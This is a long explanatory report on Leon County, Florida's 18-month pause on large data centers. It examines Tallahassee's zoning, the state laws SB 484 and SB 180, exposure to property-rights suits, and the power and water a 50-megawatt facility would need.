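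The argument also gets weaker as the data center gets smaller. Alachua's statement is about large-scale facilities, and a 10-megawatt building on an industrial street is much more like its neighbors than an 800-acre campus is. Without a size threshold in the code, staff would have to decide case by case whether a data center is too large to count as similar.

Tallahassee would have some extra trouble making this argument. A developer could compare a new data center with the city's four existing ones, and a broadly worded industrial category in the city's code could also help the developer. Florida courts generally read unclear zoning rules in the landowner's favor. But if the city's code is strict about unlisted uses, Goad's position would be stronger than Alachua's, because staff would have no similarity test to apply.

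### Would a pause have added anything?

If Goad is right, Tallahassee already has a ban, which is better than a moratorium in one respect because it has no end date. A company would first have to ask the commission to change the rules, and commissioners could decline. According to Alachua County, Florida's 2026 data center law lets local governments make this choice through their own plans and codes. In Alachua, a change requires a planning commission hearing, a county commission hearing to send the plan amendment to state agencies for review, and another to adopt it, with chances for the public to speak.

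If Goad is wrong, the city is in the position the county was in before October. Commissioners might not learn that the code doesn't ban large data centers until a developer has applied to build one, when it could be too late for new rules to cover that project.

A pause seems a low-risk way to guard against that mistake, since it would have blocked only projects that the majority believed were already illegal. The best argument against it is that it could have undermined the city's position, because a developer's lawyer could ask why Tallahassee needed to suspend applications for something it had already banned. No commissioner is on record making this argument, but it is a better reason to vote no than the claim that a pause would be redundant.

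To address the uncertainty more directly, city staff could also publish a written interpretation like Alachua's, naming the provisions they rely on, and the commission could define data centers in the code. Leon County's code did not address data centers either, and the county chose not to rely on that omission.

### Does the county's pause apply inside the city?

The county's pause almost certainly doesn't apply inside Tallahassee, because the county doesn't handle applications for land within the city limits. WFSU, however, described the county's July vote as a step toward a moratorium on large data centers "in Leon County", which includes Tallahassee.

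Under Leon County's charter, a kind of local constitution, city ordinances prevail over conflicting county ordinances inside Tallahassee, except where the charter provides for minimum environmental standards across the whole county. County Attorney Chastity Osteen explained this to a committee reviewing the charter, according to a meeting summary, *Charter review committee asks staff to study option letting county ordinances prevail*. Under Florida's constitution, as quoted in a court opinion posted by Justia, a county's charter determines which ordinance prevails. In a county without a charter, a county ordinance has no effect inside a city to the extent that it conflicts with a city ordinance.

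These rules matter only when two ordinances conflict, and a county ordinance can sometimes apply in the city alongside the city's own. In *Misty's Cafe, Inc. v. Leon County*, as summarized by Lexplug, the county had banned nude and semi-nude entertainment, and Tallahassee had banned topless entertainment. A state appeals court found no conflict under the constitution's rule for counties without a charter.

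If the county told Tallahassee to stop accepting data center applications that the city's code lets people file, the city's rules would override the county's. If the city's code already bans large data centers, as Goad said, there might be no conflict, but the county's pause would have no effect in the city.

The environmental exception probably doesn't change this, because a temporary stop on paperwork isn't much like an environmental standard. It could matter more for the permanent rules. If the county set a countywide minimum standard for groundwater pollution or stormwater runoff, that standard might apply to a data center inside Tallahassee, even though the county's zoning rules would not.

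The county has considered reversing the general rule. The charter committee asked staff for examples of conflicts and for options, rather than immediately advancing a broad amendment. It is unclear what became of the amendment on the county commission's April 2026 agenda. Even if the amendment passed, the moratorium would apply in Tallahassee only if the moratorium's text covered city land.

### What happens when land changes hands between governments?

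The city's boundary can move through annexation. This summer, landowner Jeffrey Phipps asked the city to annex 1,741.9 acres near Lake Jackson, and the public argument was about housing, traffic and the lake. The group 1000 Friends of Florida estimated that annexation could eventually have raised the number of homes allowed there from 170 to as many as 6,000.

The county's unanimous objection on July 14 started negotiation and, if necessary, nonbinding mediation, after which the city could still annex the land, according to WTXL's *Leon County votes against annexation but the debate continues with the city*. The two governments went into mediation on August 10 without reaching a solution, 1000 Friends of Florida reported. Phipps withdrew the request on August 24, about two weeks before the city's scheduled final vote. The land therefore stayed outside the city, and the county's moratorium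 has covered it since October.

If the annexation had gone through, the rules might not have changed immediately. Annexed land comes under the city's laws on the day the annexation takes effect, but existing county land use plans and zoning stay in force until the city amends its own comprehensive plan to include the land, according to the Florida House's *Effects of annexations or contractions*. It is unclear whether a moratorium counts as part of that county zoning. A landowner could argue that it only requires county staff to refuse certain applications, and that the city now handles those applications. The county could answer that the moratorium is a land use regulation like any other, so it stays in force until the city amends its plan.

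Once the city's plan covered the land, the county's pause would no longer affect it, and a proposal for a large data center there would again depend on whether Goad or Matlow had read the city's code correctly. Annexation takes only three votes on the city commission, the same number that defeated Matlow's motion.

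## Does Florida law allow a county to do this?

Florida law probably allows at least the pause itself. Florida courts accept moratoriums in principle, and a 2026 state law leaves planning for very large electricity users to local governments. But Senate Bill 180, a 2025 law, forbids many new local restrictions on development until October 1, 2027, and the commissioners adopted their pause almost a year before that date. How the two laws fit together is unsettled. The permanent rules Leon County plans to write may be harder to defend than the pause, depending on when the commissioners adopt them.

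### The 2026 data center law

Senate Bill 484 passed 31-6 in the Senate and 92-16 in the House, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex (2026). Governor Ron DeSantis signed it on May 7, 2026. The part on local planning, section 163.326 of the Florida Statutes, took effect immediately, before most of the law.

That section is two paragraphs long, and *Regular Meeting* (2026), an agenda packet from nearby Madison County, reprints it in full. In the section, the Legislature finds that data centers and other large load customers may raise unusual planning problems, and that local governments should deal with them through comprehensive plans and land development regulations. The section provides that local governments "shall maintain the authority" to use the planning powers "granted by law with respect to large load customers". DeSantis, describing the result to WTXL, said local governments were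 "ultimately in control".

The law does not use the word "moratorium," but the county could argue that its power to write rules includes the power to hold applications while it writes them. A developer could respond that the Legislature named two tools, plans and regulations, and that a stop on applications is neither. The county has the better argument because Florida courts already treated moratoriums as a normal part of land use regulation. In *WCI Communities v. City of Coral Springs* (2004), which Madison County cites, a state appeals court accepted a moratorium that was meant to preserve the status quo and was rationally related to an effort to change development rules. Leon's pause fits that description well because it gives staff time to work out the missing rules.

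Section 163.326 preserves local powers only over large load customers, the 50-megawatt category that section 366.043 defines. It is therefore much less useful to a county that wants to pause smaller projects, such as a 10-megawatt data center. That limit gave Leon County a legal reason to use the state's threshold, which it very likely did. A company can't avoid the definition by splitting the load at one site into several smaller connections.

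Section 366.043 also sets rules for electricity prices. They apply to investor-owned utilities but not to city-owned utilities or rural cooperatives, according to the Florida House of Representatives' *Data Centers* (2026), a staff analysis of a companion bill. Each investor-owned utility had to file a tariff, its official schedule of prices and terms, by October 1, 2026. The tariff must make each large load customer pay its own full cost of service, including new power lines and generation. Other customers may not bear the risk of nonpayment.

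The Public Service Commission, the state agency that regulates these utilities, may approve several ways of doing this. One is a take-or-pay contract, under which a data center pays for the capacity it reserved whether or not it uses it. The utility must also keep the right to cut a large customer's power in an emergency, and it may not knowingly serve one based in or controlled by certain foreign countries, such as China. Because these state rules respond to the complaint about neighbors' utility bills, Leon's staff don't have to solve that problem in a zoning code.

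The final law does little about secrecy beyond ending the extension of confidentiality for data center projects. The Senate's version would also have barred public agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements about data centers, but the House deleted that ban, according to the South Florida Regional Planning Council's *Data Center Resources* (2026). The ban could have helped residents who worry about hearing of a project too late.

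Legislators also considered limiting where data centers could go. According to the Florida House of Representatives analysis, the companion bill would have barred construction permits for new data centers within five miles of any home or school unless every member of the local governing body agreed to waive the rule. That would have left very little eligible land in most Florida counties. The final law sets no minimum distance, so counties have to choose their own.

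The law also bars water management districts, the regional state agencies that issue water permits, from giving a large-scale data center a permit if local zoning and the comprehensive plan prohibit the proposed water use. A local restriction could therefore block a project's water permit as well as its site plan. In addition, the law requires an independent study of large data centers, with recommendations on siting, by July 1, 2027. Leon's staff will have about two weeks to use the study if they finish their work that July, or more than three months if they finish in October.

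### What Senate Bill 180 forbids

Legislators presented SB 180 as a hurricane recovery law. For counties in the federal disaster declarations for Hurricanes Debby, Helene and Milton, all in 2024, it contains three bans, which the law firm Lowndes' *SB 180 Passes Despite Opposition* sets out. These counties may not propose or adopt:

- a moratorium on building or rebuilding on property that those hurricanes damaged;
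- "more restrictive or burdensome" changes to the comprehensive plan or land development regulations;
- "more restrictive or burdensome" procedures for reviewing and approving development.

The ban on moratoriums applies only to hurricane-damaged property, but the other two bans cover the whole county. *How Florida's 2025 Emergencies Law Sped Up Hotel Approval on Miami Beach* (Madrid, Sellers and colleagues, 2026) says the freeze on stricter plans and codes applies statewide, including in Leon County, from August 1, 2024, through October 1, 2027.

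Senate Bill 840 would have limited where the law applies and shortened the freeze, but it died in a House subcommittee on March 13 this year, according to FastDemocracy (2026). At the end of July, Madrid and colleagues still gave October 1, 2027, as the freeze's end date.

The courts haven't removed the freeze either. In December 2025 a judge refused to block it but let a constitutional challenge continue, according to WUSF's *Judge refuses to halt growth law* (2025). On March 31, 2026, Judge Angela Dempsey dismissed most of the main complaint but let claims that the law is arbitrary, too vague and an unfunded mandate on local governments proceed, according to Hoodline's *Tallahassee Judge Guts Challenge to Florida Growth Law, but Fight Rages On* (2026), an AI-assisted news article. The case is in Leon County's circuit court, but it concerns the whole state. No later ruling was found.

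Judges have enforced SB 180 against cities in at least two cases, neither of which involved data centers. In August, a circuit judge ruled that Palm Coast's increases in impact fees, which developers pay toward roads and other services, violated the law, according to the Palm Coast Observer's *Judge rules Palm Coast impact fee increases violate state law* (2026). The city was considering an appeal. FlaglerLive reported that in late 2025, an administrative law judge rejected a challenge by the city of Ocoee after the state's commerce department declared changes to the city's comprehensive plan "null and void".

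### How do the two laws fit together?

In their report on Palm Beach County's draft moratorium, county staff argue that both a pause and the rules that follow it are legal now, because SB 484 came after SB 180 and puts no limits on a county's authority over large load customers. Their argument relies on the principle that when two laws conflict, courts often prefer the newer and more specific one. SB 484 is also more specific, since it deals with one kind of development, while SB 180 deals with nearly all of them.

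The county can also argue that because SB 180 bans moratoriums only on hurricane-damaged property, legislators meant to leave other moratoriums alone. As a precaution, Palm Beach County staff still exempted property that the three hurricanes had damaged.

The opposite reading relies on the words "maintain" and "granted by law". SB 484 could mean that counties keep whatever powers they already had over large load customers, subject to the limits SB 180 had put on those powers a year earlier. Legislators who wanted an exception to those limits could have written one. They knew about the limits, because SB 840 died on the same day that the Senate gave SB 484 its final approval.

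A challenger could also avoid the argument about moratoriums by relying on SB 180's ban on more burdensome procedures. A county that used to review applications and now refuses to accept them has arguably made its procedure as burdensome as possible. This is probably the most serious threat to Leon's pause. The county would likely answer that the ban on burdensome procedures shouldn't cover moratoriums, because if it did, legislators would have had no reason to write a separate, narrower rule for them.

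The effective date of section 163.326 also helps the county somewhat. The House changed the bill so that this section would take effect immediately instead of in July, which would be odd if counties couldn't use the power to restrict anything for almost 17 more months. But the section also immediately stopped data centers from counting as electric substations, which have a streamlined approval process, and confirmed that counties could keep applying their existing rules.

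Local officials have reached different conclusions. In Santa Rosa County, Commissioner Kerry Smith cited SB 484 when proposing a 12-month pause, according to WUWF's *Santa Rosa to develop a 12-month moratorium on data centers* (2026). In neighboring Escambia County, County Attorney Alison Rogers thought a moratorium could conflict with SB 180. Rogers planned a general regulatory ordinance, modeled on environmental protection and outside the land development code, according to Rick's Blog's *Packed Chamber Pushes Commissioners Toward Data Center Ban*.

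That may not avoid the problem, because the judge in the Palm Coast case counted impact fees as a land development regulation. A court could well do the same with an environmental ordinance whose main effect is to keep data centers out. Hillsborough County's commissioners took the most cautious route, asking for a moratorium that would take effect only after October 1, 2027, or when SB 180 expires (Hillsborough County, 2026). Waiting carries little risk under SB 180 but gives developers more than a year to file applications before the moratorium begins.

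Leon's pause seems more likely than not to survive a challenge under SB 180. Two independent arguments support it, the later law and the narrow wording of the moratorium ban, and a court would need to accept only one. But if a court voided the pause, a company could immediately apply under the old code.

### Are the permanent rules at greater risk?

Leon County can't use the narrow wording of the moratorium ban to defend its permanent rules. If it adopts noise or water limits for data centers before October 1, 2027, it will be changing its land development regulations, which SB 180 restricts. The county would then need a court to accept that SB 484 created an exception.

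Whether new rules would be "more restrictive" depends on what the county's code allows today. If the code prohibits data centers because it doesn't list them, as Alachua County believes its own code does, rules that allowed a few under strict conditions would be less restrictive. If staff can already approve a data center as a kind of industrial use, the same rules would be more restrictive. Leon County's staff found only that the code doesn't address data centers, so it is unclear which reading applies.

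The simplest solution is to wait until the freeze ends on October 1, 2027. The pause lasts until at least April 13, 2028, so the commissioners will have a little over six months to adopt stricter rules without relying on SB 484. A one-year pause would probably have ended in mid-October 2027. If the commission kept to its usual second Tuesday, it would have had only one regular meeting after the freeze and before the pause ended, which isn't enough for two hearings. This may be another reason the commissioners chose 18 months, though none is on record saying so.

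SB 180 also forbids a county to *propose* stricter rules during the freeze. A staff report that describes options is probably safe, but a finished ordinance on a public agenda in August 2027 might not be. The county could have staff do the research and drafting first, then hold the hearings after October 1.

A hurricane could disrupt this plan. SB 180 separately restricts local governments within 100 miles of a hurricane's track for one year after landfall, as Madrid and colleagues explain. If a storm triggered that restriction in Leon in September 2027, the county might be unable to adopt stricter rules until September 2028, five months after the pause is due to end. It might also be unable to extend the pause. This is a real possibility because Tallahassee is about 25 miles from the Gulf coast.

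### Why two hearings?

Commissioners can't adopt an ordinance on the spot. In June, when a crowd in Escambia County demanded an immediate vote, Rogers explained that a moratorium required an ordinance and a hearing first.

Section 125.66 of the Florida Statutes sets the procedure for county ordinances. An ordinary ordinance needs one advertised hearing, but one that changes the list of uses a zoning category permits or prohibits needs two. A moratorium doesn't change that list, but it temporarily has much the same effect on one use, which is probably why county attorneys schedule two hearings. The second hearing must be at least 10 days after the first, and Leon County's were four weeks apart. At least one hearing normally has to start after 5 p.m. on a weekday, and Leon County usually schedules its public hearings for 6 p.m.

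The public notice in Madison County's packet gave the ordinance's full title, the date and place of each hearing, and the office where anyone could read the draft beforehand. It listed three hearings because the planning and zoning board held one before the county commission's two.

The county must also publish a business impact estimate, a short statement of what an ordinance will cost private companies. Madison expected its moratorium to affect no businesses. Palm Beach County estimated that its moratorium would stop about two businesses a year from filing. Leon's estimate, which should be in the papers for the October 13 vote, would show whether staff expected anyone to apply.

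A Florida court can void an ordinance because the county gave defective notice, even if the county had good reasons for passing it. A missed deadline is also much easier for an opponent to prove than a violation of the Constitution.

An ordinance's findings, the opening statements of why the county is acting, matter mainly if somebody sues. A judge deciding whether a pause serves a real planning purpose will look at them first. A finding that the code has no data center rules, backed by a staff report, is useful evidence, much more so than a finding that data centers are unpopular.

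### How could an owner sue?

It is unclear whether anyone has sued over a data center pause in Florida. Local officials don't seem confident about the law. In August, Volusia County's council was considering a six-month moratorium but told staff to prepare a complete ban instead. The Daytona Chamber warned its members in its *County Council Update* (2026) that the legality of that ban and others "remains unclear".

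A suit under SB 180 would probably be the easiest to bring. A resident or local business owner can ask a court to stop the county from enforcing a measure that violates the freeze, without having to prove a financial loss. The county can end the dispute without paying the challenger's attorney fees if it repeals the measure in time. The Florida Senate's *SB 218* (2026), a bill to amend the law, includes the deadlines: the county has 14 days after receiving written notice of a violation to announce that it will repeal the measure, and another 14 to repeal it.

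#### Taking property without payment

The Fifth Amendment requires governments to pay when they take private property for public use. An owner can argue that a regulation is so restrictive that it amounts to a taking, even if the government never claimed the land. Such claims sometimes succeed in Florida. In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court left in place a decision that a city in the Florida Keys had failed to pay landowners properly after years of increasingly restrictive zoning, according to Law360's *High Court Won't Hear Florida Takings Case*.

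The leading case on temporary pauses is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2002. Runoff from new development was feeding algae that clouded the famously clear water of Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada. The regional planning agency stopped nearly all building on the most sensitive land while it wrote a new plan. Its two consecutive moratoriums lasted 32 months in total, from August 1981 to April 1984. Hundreds of people who had bought lots there, mostly to build homes, argued that the agency owed them money because they had lost all use of their land during that time.

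The Court ruled against them, 6-3. It held that a moratorium is not automatically a taking, even if it stops all development while it lasts. Owning land includes the right to use it in the future, so land that nobody can build on for 32 months still has value because the ban will end. Courts must therefore judge each case on its circumstances, using the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), which considers how much money the owner lost, how far the rule interfered with the owner's reasonable, investment-backed expectations, and what kind of action the government took.

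The Court did not apply that test to the Tahoe moratoriums, because a lower court had ruled against the owners on it and they had not appealed that ruling. So the decision doesn't mean that every 32-month pause is legal. The majority also said that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism." But it declined to set a one-year limit, partly because the trial court had found that the agency reasonably needed the 32 months.

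Leon's 18 months is six months past that warning mark and a little over half as long as the Tahoe pause. The *Penn Central* test mostly favors the county:

- **Money lost.** The Tahoe owners could build almost nothing. Under Leon's pause, an owner can still farm the land, sell it or build whatever else the zoning allows. The loss is the extra value that a large data center might have added, for 18 months.
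- **Expectations.** The county's code never listed data centers as a permitted use, and nobody had publicly proposed a large one. An owner who paid a high price for land before the summer of 2026, with a data center company ready to lease it, would have the best case.
- **The government's action.** The pause applies to everyone, has an end date and gives staff time to write rules. Those are the features that made the Tahoe moratoriums defensible.

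This defense could weaken if staff produced nothing for a year and the commissioners then extended the pause, because an owner could argue that the planning was only an excuse.

The county's reason for making the pause 18 months long could also create a legal problem. If the county said it needed that long because SB 180 prevented stricter rules until October 2027, it would have a good answer to a claim of needless delay. But it would also seem to concede that SB 180 applies to data centers, which would hurt its defense in a suit under that law. It could avoid this by saying it wanted to stay out of an unsettled legal dispute.

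#### Florida's Harris Act

Florida also has a law, the 1995 Bert J. Harris Jr. Private Property Rights Protection Act, for owners whose losses are too small to count as a constitutional taking. An owner can claim compensation if a government action places an "inordinate burden" on an existing use of the land or on a vested right to use it in a specific way. The act came up when Bay County discussed data centers in June, according to LCP News' *County Commission Takes Vote on Resolution Concerning Data Centers* (2026).

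Temporary effects normally don't count as an inordinate burden. But in 2011 legislators added an exception for effects on development that last longer than one year, which may count depending on the circumstances. This exception is a bigger problem for Leon than the Supreme Court's remark about skepticism because it is in a statute. A 12-month pause would stay within the general rule, but Leon's will pass the one-year mark in October 2027.

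Even so, few owners in Leon County could win. An "existing use" can include a future use, but only if it is reasonably foreseeable, not speculative, suited to the land and compatible with the neighbors, and has already raised the property's market value. An owner with a signed lease from a data center company and an appraisal that reflects it might meet that standard, but an owner with 500 acres of pine trees and only a phone call from a broker would not.

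The owner must also send the county a written claim with an appraisal at least 90 days before suing, and the county must make a settlement offer. The offer can be an exemption instead of money, so the county could settle a strong claim by letting that one project go through review.

#### Companies that filed first

A company that applied before a pause has a better case than one that only planned to apply. Florida counties differ in how they treat such companies. Citrus County's attorneys said that its proposed moratorium would not apply to the industrial park rezoning, because the applicant had filed before commissioners began discussing a pause, Tampa Bay 28 reported. Palm Beach County's draft protects applications that staff have already found complete. Madison County's applies to all pending applications.

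Filing an application doesn't always, by itself, entitle a company to the old rules. Florida courts sometimes let a government apply an ordinance that was already on its way to adoption when the company filed, which planners call "zoning in progress". A company that had filed in Leon in August 2026, after the commissioners ordered the moratorium but before they adopted it, might have faced this argument. It might have responded with equitable estoppel, a doctrine that protects owners who relied in good faith on a government action, such as issuing a permit, and spent heavily as a result. A court would give great weight to how much the company had spent and what county officials had told it.

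Since no company had publicly proposed a large data center in Leon County, this kind of suit is unlikely there.

### What a careful ordinance looks like

Madison County's draft shows how a county can prepare for these suits. An earlier version had its own broad definition of data centers, with examples from cryptocurrency mining to weather modeling. The version dated June 30, 2026, uses the state's definitions instead and limits the moratorium to data centers that are large load customers. It also adds two findings that quote section 163.326. These changes brought the moratorium within the part of the law that preserves local authority.

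The other findings follow the case law. They cite *WCI Communities* and *Tahoe-Sierra*, state that the county's current rules are inadequate, and connect the pause to a study that the county manager must carry out. But the draft describes what data centers can do to groundwater and the power grid only in general terms, with no figures for Madison's own aquifer or power lines. Leon's staff report may contain more local evidence. Measurements from local utilities would give a judge more to rely on than general statements.

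Madison's pause would end on June 15, 2027, less than a year after the final hearing scheduled for July 22, 2026. The commissioners could extend it by up to 90 days at a time, but only if they found that the reasons for it still existed, staff were making reasonable progress, and more time was needed. This is a sensible way to handle the one-year problem because the county starts with a short pause and builds a record of its work by justifying each extension. Leon chose a single longer period, which is simpler and sets a firmer end date, but it will have to show by other means that it used the time well.

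The draft would also let an applicant pay $350 to ask the commissioners to exempt a particular site. The applicant would have to prove that the county could lawfully have approved the data center without the moratorium, and that waiting would cause extraordinary hardship. The commissioners would hold a public hearing and consider the applicant's existing permits, spending, contracts and loans. They would also consider whether the pause left the owner unable to earn a return in line with "reasonable investment-backed expectations", a phrase that comes almost directly from takings law.

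This procedure protects the county by letting commissioners exempt the rare applicant with a strong claim before a court orders the county to pay. It also makes early lawsuits by other owners harder, because a judge will probably ask why they didn't request an exemption first. The procedure wouldn't help the kind of project Welch hoped for in Leon, though, because an exemption depends on harm to the applicant, not benefit to the community.

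Madison's draft never mentions SB 180 and has no exemption for hurricane-damaged property, so an owner whose buildings were damaged by Helene could challenge it under the clearest of the law's three bans. Palm Beach County's draft has that exemption but no hardship procedure. A county that wanted the most protection would include both the exemption and a hardship procedure. The text of the ordinance Leon's commissioners adopted in October would show whether they did.

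## What would a large data center demand of local power and water?

Leon County's pause very likely covers data centers with a peak load of 50 megawatts or more, and one of 50 megawatts could fit in a single building. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported on a planned six-building campus in Bartow County, Georgia, where each building would cover 379,000 square feet and use up to 78 megawatts. At that ratio, a 50-megawatt data center would need about 243,000 square feet of floor, or roughly five and a half acres. A company could therefore reach the threshold on far less land than the hundreds of acres proposed in DeSoto County.

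### Power at the 50-megawatt threshold

Utilities measure energy in megawatt-hours. One megawatt-hour is the energy a steady one-megawatt load uses in an hour. A data center running at a full load of 50 megawatts for all 8,760 hours of the year would use 438,000 megawatt-hours (50 × 8,760).

A real data center would use less electricity than one running constantly at 50 megawatts. The 50-megawatt figure in state law refers to demand during the busiest 15 minutes of a month. Servers are not always busy, and cooling takes less power in January than in July. If the average load were 80% of the peak, which is only an assumption, the data center would use 350,400 megawatt-hours a year.

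Either of two utilities might have to supply a large data center's power. Tallahassee's city-owned utility serves about 124,000 customers across 221 square miles in and around the city, according to the City of Tallahassee's *2026 Ten Year Site Plan* (2026), a filing with state regulators. Talquin Electric Cooperative, which is customer-owned, serves much of the unincorporated area. Talquin gets its power from Seminole Electric Cooperative, which generates for nine local cooperatives and describes its plants in its *2025 Year in Review* (2026). The Florida Public Service Commission publishes Talquin's peak demand.

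| Local system | Size | What a 50-megawatt data center would equal |
|---|---|---|
| City utility's retail sales, 2025 | 2,796,000 megawatt-hours | 13% at 80% load, 16% flat out |
| City utility's summer peak, 2025 | 598 megawatts | 8% |
| City utility's summer generating capacity | 737 megawatts | 7% |
| Talquin's peak, 2024 | 272 megawatts | 18% |
| Seminole's total energy, 2025 | 17,691,000 megawatt-hours | 2% at 80% load |

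A data center would account for a larger share of Tallahassee's total electricity use than of its peak demand because it runs all night and most of the city's other customers don't. The city's average load is only a little over half its peak.

Talquin's yearly sales can be roughly estimated from Seminole's average load, which was about 52% of its peak in 2024. At the same ratio, Talquin would have needed about 1.25 million megawatt-hours that year. The true figure is probably a bit lower, because Seminole's nine cooperatives peak at different hours, which makes their combined load smoother than any single cooperative's. A 50-megawatt data center would add 28% or more to the energy Talquin has to buy.

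Seminole could absorb that demand more easily. It is building a 612-megawatt gas plant in Pasco County, due to start running by the end of 2026, though its existing members are growing too. For a site in Talquin's territory, the harder problem would probably be the local substation and the lines leading to it. The acting general manager of Lakeland's city-owned utility said that a big request might be manageable in one location but need a new substation or other expensive upgrades in another, according to LkldNow's *Lakeland approves one year moratorium on data centers*.

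### Does the city have 50 megawatts to spare?

Tallahassee's city utility can generate 737 megawatts and expects a summer peak of 609 in 2026, which leaves 128 megawatts spare. It can't sell all of that, because plants break down and some summers are hotter than forecast. Its rule is to have 17% more capacity than its expected peak.

With 737 megawatts of capacity, the highest peak that satisfies the rule is 737 ÷ 1.17, or about 630 megawatts. That leaves room for about 21 megawatts of new load in 2026. A data center drawing 50 megawatts at the peak would raise the peak to 659 megawatts and cut the reserve from 21% to about 12%. The utility expects energy efficiency programs to lower its peak to 591 megawatts by 2035, but even then it would have room for only about 39 megawatts of new load.

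Tallahassee would need about 34 megawatts of extra capacity to meet its own rule if the data center were connected in 2026, roughly two more of the 18.5-megawatt gas engines it already runs at its Hopkins plant west of town. Batteries could cover part of it. The city has federal funding for a 15-megawatt battery system, to be installed within five years, and is also studying new solar farms and storage, according to Tallahassee Reports' *Tallahassee to Advance Solar and Battery Storage Expansion Plans with $1m Study*.

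The reserve percentage understates the risk of breakdowns, because most of the city's power comes from two generating units. If the larger one, at 300 megawatts, failed during the 2026 summer peak, the city would be 172 megawatts short, or 222 with the data center running. It would have to import the difference from its neighbors, and the utility's studies show that the city's capacity to import power is gradually declining.

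Cold snaps have also pushed demand far above the 533-megawatt peak the utility expects in an average winter, leaving less spare capacity. On February 1, 2026, demand reached 617 megawatts at 9 a.m., close to the record of 633, according to the City of Tallahassee's *Electric System Nears All-Time Record Peak Load* (2026). Another 50 megawatts that morning would have broken the record, but the city could still have met the demand because its plants can produce 795 megawatts in cold weather.

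The utility already serves the National High Magnetic Field Laboratory, a Tallahassee research center whose demand can swing between 5 and 50 megawatts from one hour to the next. It manages these swings partly because the lab is an interruptible customer, which must cut back when power is short. A data center that accepted the same condition would put much less strain on the reserve, but it would need its own generators or batteries, or computing work that can wait a few hours.

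A data center's steady load might help at night, when demand in Tallahassee is sometimes too low to keep both main generating units running, even though the city will need both the next day. In 2025 the utility sold a net 280,000 megawatt-hours to other utilities, which it attributes to the minimum levels at which its generators can run. A data center could use some of that power locally overnight, but the utility would still need more capacity on hot afternoons.

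The utility's base forecast includes no new data centers, and none had asked to connect when it filed its plan. Its high-growth forecast, which includes several potential large loads, is 90,000 megawatt-hours above the base forecast in 2035, about a quarter of what the 50-megawatt example would use. The utility told regulators that it was "open and welcoming to large loads" and had done special studies in recent years while considering data centers. It is unclear whether a developer's interest prompted those studies.

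In the city's territory, nearly all the extra power would come from natural gas. The two solar farms by the airport produced 108,000 megawatt-hours in 2025, less than a third of what the data center would use. At the city's current rate of gas use per megawatt-hour, supplying the data center would release close to 150,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year. Buying new solar power could offset some of those emissions over a year, but the data center would still need another source at night.

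### Was Goad right about three times the city's capacity?

City Manager Reese Goad said in June that a large data center would require about three times the city's current generating capacity, WTXL reported. The city can generate 737 megawatts, so the data center would need about 2,200 megawatts. That is about five times the 432 megawatts the planned Bartow County campus would use, and about 44 times the 50-megawatt threshold.

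Goad may have meant that the city's total capacity would have to be three times what it is now. The city would then need to add about 1,500 megawatts, which is still 30 times the threshold.

The city's own utility used a smaller example in a filing a month earlier, warning that a single modern data center could demand about 737 megawatts, "essentially doubling" the size of the system within a few years. It added that a one-gigawatt data center would use more power than all of Tallahassee. These figures support Goad's general point that the city couldn't serve one of the largest AI campuses without transforming its power supply.

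But the statement is badly wrong for a data center at the threshold, which would need about 7% of the city's capacity, not 300%. If commissioners decided against a pause because they thought the city couldn't power any large data center, a request for 50 or 60 megawatts would undermine that reasoning. The city could probably serve such a project with a few more generators, so it would have to rely on its land use code to keep the project out.

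### How much water would it use?

Water use depends on how the operator cools the servers. Evaporating water is an efficient method. Water use is usually measured in liters per kilowatt-hour. At full load, a 50-megawatt data center uses 1.2 million kilowatt-hours a day, so each liter per kilowatt-hour adds up to 1.2 million liters, or about 317,000 gallons, a day.

The physics of evaporation gives a rough upper figure for cooling water. Evaporating a liter carries away about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so removing all of a data center's heat this way takes about 1.5 liters per kilowatt-hour. The remaining water gets saltier, so the operator has to flush some out and replace it, which can bring the total to around 2 liters. Actual use varies with the weather and water quality.

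| Cooling method | Rough water use per kilowatt-hour | Gallons a day at 50 megawatts, full load |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed loop cooled by outside air | Close to 0 | Very little beyond restrooms and landscaping |
| Evaporation for about half the year's cooling | 1 liter | 317,000, averaged over the year |
| Evaporation all year | 2 liters | 634,000 |

An estimate by the International Energy Agency falls near the middle of this range. According to the Florida House of Representatives, the agency estimated that a 100-megawatt data center uses about as much water as 2,600 households, so one half that size would use about as much as 1,300. If a household uses 200 to 300 gallons a day, that is 260,000 to 390,000 gallons a day. The estimate leaves out the sometimes substantial amount of water that power plants use to make the electricity.

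Much larger water-use figures appear in public debate. MediaJustice (2025), an advocacy group that opposes many data center projects, cites an Amazon proposal in Bessemer, Alabama, that would require 2 million gallons a day and a facility in Coweta County, Georgia, that could use 9 million. Even if it used evaporative cooling all year, a data center would need to draw roughly 160 megawatts to use the first amount and 700 to use the second. Those figures are a good guide to what a bigger campus might request, but not to what a project at Leon's threshold would need.

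Without a confirmed figure for local pumping from the Floridan aquifer, this comparison relies on an estimate of the city's water use. About 200,000 people live in the city. At 100 to 130 gallons per person per day, including business use, they would need 20 to 26 million gallons a day. The 50-megawatt data center with the most water-intensive cooling would add about 2% or 3% to that total. A 2.2-gigawatt campus cooled the same way would use around 28 million gallons a day, more than the estimate for the whole city.

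An extra 2% or 3% wouldn't drain a large aquifer, but a yearly average can hide seasonal and local problems. Evaporative cooling uses the most water in hot weather, when residents are also watering their lawns. A cluster of new wells can lower the water level in private wells nearby while having almost no effect a few miles away. Leon's staff would need a hydrologist's study of the site, which the county could require as part of a zoning application.

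The data center would also have to dispose of the flushed water. At half a liter per kilowatt-hour, that would be about 160,000 gallons a day of salty wastewater, possibly containing chemicals that keep the cooling equipment clean. Palm Beach County staff included water disposal among the significant impacts they had identified, but they gave no measurements.

A sealed cooling system saves water, but it uses more electricity because fans and chillers replace evaporation. It uses the most on hot afternoons, when Tallahassee's power reserve is smallest. A ban on evaporative cooling would therefore protect the aquifer but add to the load on the grid.

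Reclaimed water, which is treated wastewater, avoids much of this trade-off. The DeSoto County developer plans to use reclaimed water from Arcadia's sewage plant and collect stormwater in ponds, according to Business Observer's *Texas developer proposes multibillion-dollar data center to be built in rural DeSoto*. Reclaimed water would work in Leon County only if there were enough of it and a pipe to the site. Rural land is less likely to have that pipe.

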